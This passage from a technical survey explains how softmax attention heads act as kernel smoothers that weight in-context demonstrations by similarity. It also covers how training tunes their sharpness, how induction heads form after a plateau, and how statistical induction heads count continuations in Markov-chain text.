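a test input (1, 0) and a demonstration (0, 1) have a score of 1, but if they swap roles the score is 0. Craig and Tibshirani note that the matrix in an attention head is typically dense and non-symmetric. The weights may still be a Gaussian function of the distance between queries and keys, but this is no longer a distance between inputs. The same input can have its query in one place and its key in another, so an exact repeat of the test input isn't necessarily the closest demonstration.

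### Sharpness as bandwidth

Since the variance of the Gaussian is $1/\beta$, choosing the sharpness amounts to choosing the bandwidth of a kernel smoother. Suppose each label is the true value $f(u_i)$ plus independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of the prediction, measured against the true value at the test input, is

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i f(u_i) - f(u_*)\Big)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$$

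The first term is the squared bias, which arises when the average includes demonstrations whose true values differ from the test input's. The second is the variance from label noise, which equals $\sigma^2/n$ for a plain average of $n$ labels and rises to $\sigma^2$ when the head copies one label.

For example, let the true function be $f(x) = x^2$, with demonstrations at the whole numbers from −3 to 3 and a noise variance of 1. The test input is 0, where the true value is 0, and the weights are Gaussian:

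| Sharpness β | Squared bias | Variance from noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.00 | 0.14 | 16.14 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a low β, the prediction includes distant points where the function is much higher, while with a high β it depends on a single noisy label. The best β here is about 2.6. If the noise variance is only 0.1, the best β rises to about 6 because there is less noise to average out.

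### How training sets the sharpness

Collins and colleagues proved that attention trained to minimize its prediction error should make the same trade-off. Their measure of how fast a function changes is its Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the distance between the inputs. One of their results concerns functions made of two linear pieces, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Writing $\Lambda = nL^2/\sigma^2$, the best sharpness satisfies

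$$c_1\, \Lambda^{1/(d+2)} \le \beta \le c_2\, \Lambda^{2/(d+2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on the dimension. The bounds rise with steeper functions and longer prompts and fall with noisier labels. A long prompt allows a narrow window because it is more likely to contain a demonstration close to the test input. The dependence is weak, however. In five dimensions, a hundredfold increase in the number of demonstrations multiplies the lower bound by 1.9 and the upper bound by 3.7.

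The theorem describes the optimum, and the experiments tested what training does. In five dimensions, the learned matrix grew larger when the functions were steeper or the prompts longer, and grew more slowly with more noise. The same happened with cosine functions, which the theorem does not cover.

This adaptation happens during training, and the head's sharpness then stays the same for every prompt. Collins and colleagues tested the consequences with functions of different shapes and steepness. A head trained on linear functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1 also predicted cosine functions well if they were equally steep. Heads trained on cosine functions ten times steeper or ten times flatter did much worse, although those functions had the right shape. The heads had therefore learned how strongly to favour nearby inputs, and almost nothing about the form of the function.

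Linear attention has no setting that narrows the window, because multiplying its $M$ by a constant multiplies every label's contribution equally. For the two-piece functions, Collins and colleagues proved that linear attention's error stays above a fixed multiple of $L^2$ however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

In some tasks no finite sharpness is best. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, trained a softmax layer to output the label of the demonstration closest to the test input. The inputs were random points on a sphere, so they had equal length. The labels could be random too, so the labels of more distant demonstrations didn't help. They proved that gradient descent brings the error to zero as the sharpness grows without limit. The proof assumes that training starts with zero sharpness and a strong penalty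 that stops the test input from attending to itself.

Li and colleagues also bounded the error when the trained layer is applied to a new distribution of points on the sphere. After enough training, the layer still behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule if the nearest demonstration is closer, by some margin, than every demonstration with a different label. Near ties between demonstrations with different labels remain difficult because the layer's finite sharpness splits the weight between them.

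A majority vote among several neighbours is harder to reproduce than copying from one. *K*-nearest-neighbour prediction gives equal votes to the *K* closest demonstrations and ignores the rest, but softmax weights decrease gradually with distance. With *K* = 3, if a prompt's only demonstrations are an A at a squared distance of 0.1 and two Bs at 0.5, the right answer is B, which requires a β below about 3.5. If another prompt has two Bs and an A at a squared distance of 0.5 and ten As at 0.9, the right answer is still B, but it requires a β above about 11.5, so no single β works for both prompts.

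*One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a single pass through one softmax layer cannot answer every k-nearest neighbor problem correctly, whatever its weights. According to the paper, one layer can learn the rule if it works in intermediate steps, called a chain of thought.

Even where greater sharpness always helps, training may increase it slowly. *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context* (Le, Lok and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related task in which the prompt lists numbers between 0 and 1, labelled by whether they are below a hidden threshold. The head estimates the threshold by averaging the numbers instead of the labels, and it does best by attending to the largest number below the threshold. In idealised training with unlimited data, the head first learns the right balance between a number's label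 and its size. The sharpness then grows as the fourth root of training time, and the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the sharpness, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as much training. Progress slows because a sharper head makes smaller errors, which produce smaller gradients.

Le and colleagues also considered training on $m$ tasks with $n$ examples each. For a new prompt with $N$ examples, they bound the error by $1/N + 1/\min(m, n)$, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the head was trained on prompts with 100 examples, giving it a prompt with 10,000 does little to improve the bound. The result assumes that the head is fairly sharp at the start of training.

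### Prompt length and dimension

The trade-off between bias and noise also determines how quickly the error can fall as the prompt gets longer. In $d$ dimensions, a window of width $h$ contains a number of demonstrations proportional to $n h^d$. Averaging their labels leaves a variance proportional to $1/(nh^d)$. If the function has a bounded Lipschitz constant, the squared bias is at most proportional to $h^2$. The two are equal when $h$ is proportional to $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, which gives

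$$\text{squared error} \propto n^{-2/(d+2)}$$

No method can achieve a faster rate for every function this smooth. Because β is proportional to $1/h^2$, the best β grows as $n^{2/(d+2)}$, the upper end of the range that Collins and colleagues found.

Adding demonstrations reduces the error much more slowly as the dimension increases. Halving the squared error takes 4 times as many demonstrations in two dimensions, 64 times as many in ten and 2,048 times as many in twenty. Language models represent tokens with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so if all of them mattered, averaging over neighbours would need too many demonstrations to be practical.

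The inputs may vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates, though. Photographs of an object on a turntable contain thousands of pixels, but one angle determines them all. The mathematical description is a manifold, a curved surface of low dimension $d$ inside a space of high dimension $D$. Shen and colleagues proved that the rate for transformers can depend on the smaller number. For functions with a bounded Lipschitz constant, a transformer that minimizes its error on $\Gamma$ training tasks has an expected squared error on a new task of at most

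$$C_1\, n D^3 \sqrt{\frac{\log(nD\Gamma)}{\Gamma}} + C_2\, n^{-2/(d+2)} (\log n)^{1 + 3d/2}$$

The first term is the error from learning the averaging method from a limited number of tasks. The second is the classical rate with an extra logarithmic factor and with $d$ instead of $D$ in the exponent. In simulations by Shen and colleagues, longer prompts reduced the error faster for networks trained on more tasks, as the bound implies.

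The bound is far too loose to predict the accuracy of a real model. For the surface of a sphere, $d$ is 2 and $D$ is 3. With 32 demonstrations, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term becomes the larger one only after more than 20 million training tasks, but the experiment on attention weights used 50,000. For such a surface, the second term is proportional to $(\log n)^4/\sqrt{n}$, which rises until about 3,000 demonstrations and then falls. The proof also assumes noise-free labels.

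Collins and colleagues' result on relevant directions suggests another way to avoid the problem. If the query and key matrices discard the irrelevant features, the effective dimension is the number of features that affect the label.

### One step of kernel gradient descent

The same average can also be interpreted as the result of fitting a function to the demonstrations. Linear attention can carry out a step of gradient descent on a linear function. Dragutinović and colleagues showed that softmax attention does something similar with a more flexible function, a sum of bumps centred on the demonstrations. The kernel sets the shape of the bumps, and gradient descent sets their heights.

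Suppose there are $C$ possible labels. The function starts at zero everywhere, so it gives each label a probability of $1/C$. One step of size $\eta$ on the demonstrations, with the same loss that language models use, then produces these logits for the test input:

$$\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(y_i - \frac{1}{C}\right) K(u_*, u_i)$$

The $1/C$ adds the same amount to every label's logit and cancels in the output softmax. What remains is a sum of the labels, each multiplied by its similarity to the test input. Attention divides this sum by the total similarity, and the value and output matrices multiply the result by some constant $c$. The logits are therefore $c\,\hat{y}$, which equals the gradient step if the step size is

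$$\eta = \frac{c\, n}{\sum_j K(u_*, u_j)}$$

The step size is smaller when many demonstrations are close to the test input and larger when few are. Suppose the similarities are 0.8 for a demonstration labelled A and 0.4 for one labelled B. Attention gives them weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the same weights it would give if the similarities were 0.02 and 0.01. With a fixed step size, the difference between the two logits would be 40 times smaller in the second case, and the two labels would get nearly equal probabilities.

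The two interpretations give identical predictions, so comparing outputs cannot show which is right. But they suggest different things that additional layers might do. A second gradient step would use the errors that remain after the first, raising a label's bump only where the current prediction was too low. Averaging the original labels again would not make that correction.

Dragutinović and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on an artificial task to see whether they learn this solution. Each prompt had five randomly placed class centres on a sphere, which the model did not see, and 100 demonstrations labelled by their closest centre. In five dimensions, the trained network's predictions nearly matched those of the adaptive gradient step. In three dimensions, the researchers read the two constants directly from the trained weights and found values corresponding to a β of about 11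 and a $c$ of about 7. Changing them moderately made the match visibly worse. The learned kernel was narrow in two dimensions and wider in higher dimensions, where fewer demonstrations are close to the test input. In ten dimensions the match was less exact, apparently because $c$ was still growing when training stopped.

They then tested the kernel width and the adaptive step size separately. With the width fixed at β = 1, softmax attention did much worse than the full version. A gradient step with a well-chosen width and a constant step size was almost as accurate as full softmax attention but had a higher loss. The algebra explains this result. For a given width, the step size multiplies every label's logit by the same positive number, so it changes the model's confidence but not its predicted label. The adaptive step raises confidence when the test input is in a sparse area. This helped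 in the artificial task, where such areas usually contain only one class, but it would be a disadvantage if the test input were unlike anything in the prompt.

A minority of the trained networks, especially when there were few classes, instead attended to the demonstrations furthest from the test input and subtracted their labels. This corresponds to negative β and negative $c$ in the formula. The attention weights of such a head would look like the opposite of the weighted-average predictor's, even though its answers could be just as good.

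### A model that has to average labels

Instead of asking whether a trained model averages labels, one can force it to and measure what it loses. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, did this with TabICL, a transformer for data tables. TabICL receives labelled rows as demonstrations and predicts the label of a new row. Its last stage is normally a small neural network. In the modified model, KernelICL, this stage is a weighted average of the labels, with weights that depend on learned vectors for the rows. Miftachov and colleagues trained the vectors and the average together on artificial datasets and tested the result on 55 real ones, each with two possible labels:

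| Final stage | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average with a Gaussian kernel | 82.87% |
| Average with a dot-product kernel | 82.88% |
| Average over *k* nearest neighbours | 82.79% |
| Neural network with the same additional training | 82.91% |
| Original TabICL, single run | 83.05% |
| Original TabICL, average of 32 runs | 83.33% |

The average does 0.03 to 0.12 percentage points worse than the neural network that had the same additional training, which is the fairest comparison. Even its gap of about half a point to the 32-run version was not statistically significant in the paper's ranking of the methods.

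Before the final average, many layers of TabICL have compared the rows with each other and with the labels. These layers can account for most of the accuracy by placing rows with the same likely label close together, so the small loss in accuracy doesn't show that TabICL as a whole works like a single averaging head. A task with two labels, both present in the context, also avoids the formula's main weakness, which is that it can't give an answer that isn't among the labels.

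The choice of similarity mattered slightly more than the choice between averaging and a neural network. TabICL normally represents a row differently depending on whether it is a labelled demonstration or the test input. Miftachov and colleagues passed the demonstrations through the last part of the transformer a second time, as test inputs, so that identical rows had identical vectors. Without this step, the Gaussian version's accuracy fell to 82.44%.

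In a set of diabetes records, the five patients that the model chose for a test patient were much closer to that patient in blood glucose and body-mass index than the ordinary nearest neighbours were, but less close in skin thickness and insulin. Blood glucose and body-mass index are the main risk factors in the medical literature. The nearest-neighbour rule was right for 75.3% of the 154 test patients with the learned similarity, compared with 68.8% with the ordinary distance.

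Miftachov and colleagues wanted a model whose predictions people could check by looking at the labelled rows behind them, but meeting this goal lowered accuracy more than averaging itself did. At its most accurate setting, the Gaussian version spread its weight as widely as an equal average over 29% of the labelled rows, or about 290 rows in a table of 1,000. Restricting the nearest-neighbour version to five rows made its predictions easy to check but lowered its accuracy from 82.79% to 81.28%.

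## A two-parameter induction head and how training finds it

A head that averages labels by similarity relies on an earlier head to copy each input to the position of its label. A transformer starts training with neither head, and each is of little use without the other. Yet induction heads appeared within a short stretch of training in the models Olsson and colleagues studied. As Barez and colleagues point out, ablating a head in a finished model only shows that the behaviour depends on the head at that stage, so it can't explain how the heads form. In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) studied this process in a small network, and then in a simplified version where two parameters describe the whole induction head.

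### A task with two solutions

Each prompt has eight demonstrations and a test input. The inputs are 63-dimensional vectors from $K$ classes, typically several hundred or more. Each class has a random centre $\mu_k$ with a length of about 1, and an input from that class is

$$u = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

where $\eta$ is fresh random noise and $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.1. Inputs from the same class are therefore nearly identical, while inputs from different classes are nearly orthogonal. Before training, Reddy assigns one of 32 labels to each class. At least one demonstration in the prompt comes from the test input's class.

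The network can solve this task through in-weights learning, by memorizing the label of every class, or through in-context learning, by copying the label of the matching demonstration. Either can bring the training loss to zero. To tell them apart, Reddy first tests the network on prompts that almost never include the test input's class, so only memorized labels help. A second test uses prompts with new classes and random labels, where the network can only rely on the demonstrations.

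The network has two attention layers with one head each. A three-layer MLP classifier then turns the vector at the last position into probabilities for the 32 labels.

### Content, buffer and three parameters

In the simplified version, every position has two separate vectors. Its content $c_i$ is the input or label at that position, and its buffer $b_i$ starts empty. The first layer fills the buffer with an average of the contents up to that position:

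$$b_i = \sum_{j \le i} a^{(1)}_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad a^{(1)}_{ij} \propto \exp\big(\beta_1\,[\,j = i-1\,]\big)$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\beta_1 = 0$, each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. As $\beta_1$ grows, the layer becomes a previous-token head, and the buffer at each label comes to hold the input before it.

In the second layer, the test input compares its own content $u_*$ with the buffers:

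$$a^{(2)}_j \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, b_j \cdot u_* + \beta_2\,[\,j \text{ is a label position}\,]\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the sharpness of the match (β in the weighted-average predictor), and $\beta_2$ is a preference for label positions regardless of what their buffers hold. The layer averages the contents with these weights and passes the result and the test input's own content to the classifier. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are very large, the average is the weighted-average predictor with sharpness $\alpha$.

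Reddy fixed $\beta_2$ at 0 to test whether training needs the preference for label positions. Attention to the previous token and to the correct label still developed in the same way, with the same sudden jump. Removing the preference also has little effect on the trained circuit. If the previous-token step is perfect and $\alpha$ is 6, a single matching label gets a weight of 0.98 when attention covers only the eight labels and 0.96 when it covers all 17 positions. Without $\beta_2$, the induction head has two parameters, $\beta_1$ and $\alpha$.

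### Why matching needs the previous-token step

Suppose exactly one of the $N$ demonstrations matches the test input. In the first layer, the label of that demonstration gives the input before it a share $e^{\beta_1}/(e^{\beta_1} + N_1)$ of its attention, where $N_1$ is the number of other positions it can attend to. This number depends on where the demonstration is, but it averages $N$, so Reddy uses $N$. The label's score in the second layer is therefore

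$$y = \alpha\, \frac{e^{\beta_1}}{e^{\beta_1} + N}$$

If the other $2N$ positions all score zero, the weight on the correct label is

$$a = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y} + 2N}$$

One softmax is nested inside the other, and $y$ is the sharpness that the circuit actually achieves. With eight demonstrations, the weight on the correct label is:

| | β₁ = 0 | β₁ = 2 | β₁ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
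| α = 3 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| α = 6 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

At $\beta_1 = 0$, raising $\alpha$ from 3 to 6 adds only 0.03 to the weight, but at $\beta_1 = 5$ it adds 0.43. Matching therefore helps only once the previous-token step works. The previous-token step doesn't help alone either, since the top row stays at 1/17 for every $\beta_1$.

The value of 0.11 is slightly too high. When the first layer attends evenly, it also leaves traces of the matching input in other buffers, and those positions draw attention away from the correct label. Including them lowers the weight to about 0.08, averaged over the eight positions where the match could be.

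### Which training data favour in-context learning

Reddy designed the task to explain results by Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They had trained a 12-layer transformer on labelled images of handwritten characters. In-context learning improved with burstiness, meaning the same class appears several times in a prompt. It also improved when they raised the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800. In-weights learning got worse in each case.

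Reddy found the same pattern in the two-layer network. More classes, more burstiness and more variation within each class each increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. The two-parameter induction head, with the classifier on top, reproduced all these effects.

The likely explanation is that the network learns both solutions independently, and whichever one brings the loss close to zero first leaves little training signal for learning the other. More classes and more variation within each class slow memorization, while burstiness speeds up in-context learning by providing more demonstrations to copy from. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports a related effect, in which networks trained on burstier prompts tended to skip an early phase of memorizing pairs.

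*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) provides direct evidence for the race. In its experiments, networks trained on data below a threshold of diversity memorized, while those trained above it formed an induction head, with few cases in between. Slowing down learning in the induction circuit alone moved the threshold, so the speed of learning must help determine which solution a network learns.

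Natural language allows a network to learn both solutions, because a few words are very common and most are rare. Reddy imitated this with a Zipfian distribution, in which a class's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The network memorized the common classes, while the many rare ones continued to favor learning from the prompt. It never memorized the rare classes, because in-context learning had already brought their loss close to zero.

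The trade-off also depends on what the prompts contain. When some of Reddy's training prompts lacked the test input's class, in-context learning could no longer solve every case, and the network always ended up with the in-weights solution. Adding prompts with new classes and random labels made the network learn both solutions. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, found in-context learning even though 10% of their prompts were not bursty. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025), greater burstiness improved in-context learning while in-weights performance stayed about the same.

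Reddy's simulations also differ from other work because in-context learning never faded once it appeared. In the experiments that Dragutinović and colleagues review, models that can use either the prompt or memory first learn from the prompt and then gradually switch to memory. Reddy suggests that larger networks may slowly memorize a finite training set, which his small network could not do with freshly drawn inputs.

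However, in-context learning may give way to a mix of memory and context rather than to pure memory. The networks in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) ended up recalling the label from their weights, but only if that label also appeared in the prompt. Such a network would do badly on both of Reddy's tests, because it has no memory of the new classes in one, and the other leaves the test input's class out of the prompt, which usually leaves out its label too. In-context learning dominated for a time before this mixed strategy took over when there were 12,800 classes with 20 images each, but it never emerged with 1,600 classes and five images each.

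### The slow phase before the jump

To study the transition, Reddy trained mostly on prompts with new classes and random labels. Accuracy on these prompts rose slowly at first, then jumped to nearly 100%. Before the jump, the attention weights showed no sign of a previous-token head or of matching. The network had only learned to guess one of the eight labels in the prompt, which raises accuracy from 1/32 (3%) to 1/8 (12.5%). The order of events was very similar in all six runs.

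A further simplification explains the order of events. Let $\xi$ measure how well the classifier recognizes labels, that is, how much more strongly its output for a label responds to that label's vector than to another's. Let $L$ be the number of possible labels, and let $a' = 1/(e^y + 2N)$ be the weight on each incorrect label in the prompt. The loss is then

$$\log\Big(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-\xi(a - a')} + (L-N)\,e^{-\xi a}\Big)$$

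The second term comes from the incorrect labels in the prompt, and the third from labels that are not in the prompt. All three parameters start at zero. Changing $\alpha$ has no effect while $\xi$ is zero, because $\xi$ multiplies both exponents. Changing $\beta_1$ has no effect while $\alpha$ is zero, because $\alpha$ multiplies the whole of $y$. So only $\xi$ can lower the loss at first, by ruling out the labels that are not in the prompt. With eight demonstrations and 32 labels, this can lower the loss from $\log 32$, or 3.47, to $\log 8$, or 2.08.

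As $\xi$ grows, increasing $\alpha$ becomes useful, and then increasing $\beta_1$ does too. Because each parameter makes the others more useful, the loss drops suddenly after a long period of slow progress. Reddy describes the early phase as a curriculum that emerges from training itself, in which learning an easy but poor strategy makes the better one learnable.

This account predicts trouble if every possible label appears in every prompt. When $L = N$, the third term vanishes. Until the network begins to match, $a$ equals $a'$, so the second term doesn't depend on $\xi$ either. The initial slope of the loss in $\xi$ has size

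$$\frac{L-N}{L\,(2N+1)}$$

which is 0.044 with 32 labels and 0 with eight. Reddy trained the minimal model with eight labels and eight demonstrations, and only two of the six runs learned the in-context solution. The other four slowly settled on a worse one. The full two-layer network behaved in the same way, learning reliably for several combinations of $L$ and $N$ when there were more labels than demonstrations, but not when the numbers were equal.

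The slow phase therefore helps greatly in this task but is not necessary, since two runs succeeded without it. Reddy notes that language models might not need it. Many of them use the same vectors to read and predict tokens, which could make $\xi$ large from the start.

### What the model takes for granted

The model's two parameters control only where the heads attend. The separate buffer is built in, and the first layer copies content into it perfectly. A real transformer has to learn to write the copied input into a part of the residual stream where it won't interfere with the label, and the second layer has to learn to read it from there. Reddy's matching is also simpler. It uses the plain dot product, so training can adjust the sharpness but not which features count.

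Each layer also has only one head, although real networks often have several that do similar work. Each input occupies a single position, as in the derivation of the weighted-average predictor.

The classifier is the least simplified part of the model. Reddy gave it three layers because fewer could not memorize all the classes, and it does all of the in-weights learning. It also processes the average that the induction head produces, so the model's output can differ from the weighted-average predictor's even when their weights match. The loss formula replaces this classifier with the single number $\xi$ and leaves out the randomness of training and the input vectors that the second layer also averages.

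### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, consider Reddy's evidence from attention weights correlational. They instead forced parts of the network to behave like the finished circuit from the start of training, which they call clamping, and observed how the rest learned. Their prompts had two demonstrations with labels drawn at random from five, so memorization didn't help. The networks first reached a plateau at 50% accuracy, where they chose between the two labels in the prompt. This plateau matches Reddy's slow phase.

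They first allowed only one head in the second layer, and the drop in loss took about 200,000 training steps. Giving the network perfect attention to the previous token barely changed the shape of this drop. Also giving it the first layer's copied content, cleanly separated from each token's own vector, shortened the drop to about 75,000 steps. When the network had to learn only how to match in the second layer, or only how to copy the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly with little or no plateau.

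Singh and colleagues conclude that the first layer, the match and the copy interact. These parts correspond closely to Reddy's $\beta_1$, $\alpha$ and $\xi$, although Singh and colleagues present them as a different set. Reddy had also intervened, by fixing $\beta_2$ and changing the number of labels. Singh and colleagues revise Reddy's account more substantially on the buffer. Supplying the attention pattern alone made little difference, so much of the first layer's contribution to the delay seems to come from copying the content and keeping it separate, which Reddy's model assumes from the start.

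The effect of extra labels is harder to reconcile with Reddy's formula. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, more classes delayed the drop by slowing the match, and more labels delayed it by slowing the copy. In the formula, adding labels while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed makes the initial slope steeper, which should make the drop come sooner. The mismatch probably arises because the formula uses one $\xi$ for all labels. A real output layer has to learn each label separately, and each label appears less often when there are more of them.

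The full network had eight heads in the second layer, and several became induction heads. The strongest could reach 98% accuracy alone, but removing it lowered the network's accuracy by only about one percentage point because the others compensated. Any one head could learn the task in a network trained without the others, though it took longer. The extra heads speed up training, so a model with one head per layer should describe the order of events more accurately than their timing.

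### How long the plateau lasts

In the idealised network of Muşat and colleagues, three numbers come to dominate the weights, which supports Reddy's choice of three parameters. Reddy chose them by hand, whereas Muşat and colleagues derived theirs from the training process and matched them one by one to $\beta_1$, $\alpha$ and $\xi$. When they allowed only these three to change, the induction head emerged slightly sooner than in full training. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports a similar structure in a task that also permits memorization. Three directions in the weights implement in-context learning, and a competing fourth implements in-weights learning.

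Muşat and colleagues also proved that the three parameters always emerge in the same order. The output layer emerges first, after a time proportional to the number of demonstrations $N$. The match and then the previous-token step follow, after times proportional to $N^2$. The match can emerge before the step it depends on because a first layer that attends evenly still copies a little of each input to its label, which gives the second layer a weak signal to learn from. Once the match exists, the previous-token step gets a strong training signal and develops quickly.

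Reddy's formula suggests where the square comes from. At the start, the untrained first layer dilutes the matching input by a factor of $N+1$, and the untrained second layer dilutes the correct label by a factor of $2N+1$. A small increase in $\alpha$ therefore raises the correct label's score, relative to another label in the prompt, by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\xi}{(N+1)(2N+1)}$$

This falls by a factor of 3.7 when $N$ rises from 8 to 16. The proof by Muşat and colleagues requires all weights to start at zero, all input and label vectors to be orthogonal, and the matching demonstration to be the last one in the prompt.

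Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, measured the delay in ordinary small transformers with MLPs. The task was to recall which token had followed a given token in a list of pairs. They defined the plateau as the training time needed to reach 5% accuracy, and found that it followed

$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\; N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\; N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

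where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau 4.8 times as long, and doubling the vocabulary makes it 1.7 times as long. The exponent of 2.25 is close to the theoretical value of 2, although the networks and the training method were different. Zucchet and colleagues also suspect that it is so high because two attention layers have to learn together. Both layers formed in a single transition, which agrees with Reddy.

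They built a simpler model to explain the delay, with one attention layer that has to find a single relevant position out of $T$. A weight matrix then has to learn the right output from it. Each part learns slowly until the other has made progress. For $d$-dimensional inputs, if the relevant token appears $B$ times, the plateau lasts for a time roughly proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{B}$$

This revises Reddy's explanation of the sudden jump, which relied on a chain of softmaxes across several layers. One attention layer and a linear output are enough to produce a plateau and a sharp drop. The model also gives a reason that burstiness favours in-context learning. When the relevant token appears more often, evenly spread attention already gives it more weight, so the circuit forms earlier.

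In the recall task, repeating the relevant token within the prompt made in-context learning emerge up to four times sooner. Showing certain tokens more often across the training data roughly halved the delay. Too much repetition, however, could lead networks to choose the most frequent answer in the list, which works without any matching when the test token appears several times in a prompt. Networks that learned this shortcut failed on prompts without repetition.

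### Sudden in training time and sudden in data

A plateau followed by a rapid drop can still be a continuous process. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) asked whether the previous-token step involves a discontinuity. They isolated the step in a single attention layer that had to output the preceding token at every position. They used a Bayesian theory to calculate which attention pattern best balances fitting the data against a preference for small weights, rather than following training step by step.

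With softmax attention, the best solution jumps from near-even attention to attending to the previous token once the number of training sequences passes a threshold. In one setting the jump came at about 300 sequences, and networks trained in the usual way closely matched the prediction. This threshold grows roughly as $T(\ln T)^2$ for sequences of length $T$. With linear attention, the solution instead changed gradually from even attention to copying.

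Lavie and colleagues infer that no measurement taken below the threshold would show that softmax attention is about to start copying. Reddy's networks did improve before the jump, but at guessing labels from the prompt. The two attention patterns of the induction head appeared only at the jump. The Bayesian theory also compares networks trained on different amounts of data, while Reddy follows one network over time, so a jump as data increases doesn't imply a jump during training. And Lavie and colleagues train the layer directly to find the previous token, whereas in an induction head that step reduces the loss only through the second layer. They call the two-layer case the natural next step and leave open whether the transition there would be of the same kind.

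Evidence from language models suggests that a gradual build-up precedes the sudden change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads. These samples were spread evenly over training, although the heads' induction scores rose abruptly. Masking 95% of the samples during the critical period did not stop the heads from forming. The data in that period therefore contained no special trigger, but the experiments do not identify what had been building up. The slow growth of $\xi$ in Reddy's model is one candidate.

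## Matching longer contexts, from exact counts to smoothed estimates

A model can treat every earlier position in ordinary text as a demonstration, whose input is the last few tokens and whose label is the token that came next. If inputs are two words long, the test input in "the old dog chased an old cat past the old" is "the old". One earlier input matches it exactly and has the label "dog". Another, "an old", matches in one word out of two and has the label "cat". An induction head that uses only exact matches predicts "dog", while one that also counts partial matches gives "cat" some probability too.

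Classical language models used the same idea. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the previous $n-1$ words, using counts from a large corpus. An induction head can count only within the prompt, so it runs short of examples much sooner.

### Induction heads that count

Researchers usually study this on Markov chains. In a chain of order $k$, the probability of the next token depends only on the last $k$ tokens, the context $u$:

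$$P(x_{t+1} = m \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \pi_u(m), \qquad u = (x_{t-k+1}, \dots, x_t)$$

With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, there are $|V|^k$ contexts, each with its own distribution $\pi_u$. The experimenters draw new distributions for every sequence, so a network has to estimate them from that sequence.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers without MLPs, mainly on chains of order 1 with two or three tokens. By the end of training, the networks had formed an induction circuit whose second layer attended to all the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. They call this a statistical induction head, because it estimates a distribution instead of retrieving a single token. They also wrote down weights for such a circuit. As its sharpness grows, its prediction approaches the observed frequency

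$$\frac{N_u(m)}{N_u}$$

where $N_u$ is the number of times the current context has occurred before and $N_u(m)$ is the number of those times that $m$ came next.

The networks learned this in stages. They first gave every token equal probability, then predicted from how often each token had appeared in the sequence, and after a long plateau switched quickly to counting pairs. The plateau resembles the one Reddy found on labelled pairs, but the early strategy helped Reddy's networks learn to match, whereas it seems to delay these networks. When Edelman and colleagues used chains in which token frequencies carry no information, their networks learned to count pairs much faster. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers a reason for such plateaus: estimators that use too short a context are nearly stationary points of training, where the gradient is almost zero.

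For longer contexts, the first layer has to bring several earlier tokens to each position. Edelman and colleagues found that networks with three heads per layer came close to the best possible loss on chains of order 2, while networks with one head per layer did no better than counting pairs. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that one head per layer is enough in principle for chains of any order $k$, in two-layer transformers with MLPs and layer normalization. Its constructions combine a whole context into one vector by weighting its tokens 1, 3, 9 and so on. The matching head then compares two such vectors by cosine similarity, which equals 1 only if the contexts are identical.

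A deeper network can also gather the tokens one layer at a time. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer on strings from randomly generated artificial languages (*In-Context Language Learning*, 2024). The heads in the second and third layers each attended to the previous token, so together they gave every position access to the two tokens before it. The head in the fifth layer then attended to tokens whose two predecessors matched the last two tokens of the input.

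### When exact matches run out

Exact counting worked well for Edelman and colleagues because a chain with two or three tokens revisits each of them often. Exact matches quickly become rarer with longer contexts and larger vocabularies. With five tokens and $k = 2$, there are 25 possible contexts, and a sequence of 32 tokens has 30 earlier positions to compare with the current one. If all contexts were equally likely and independent, the current one would have 1.2 exact matches on average, and none about 29% of the time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token contexts.

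Without a match, the observed frequency is zero divided by zero. With a single match, the formula gives one token a probability of 1 and all others 0, so the loss is infinite if one of the others comes next.

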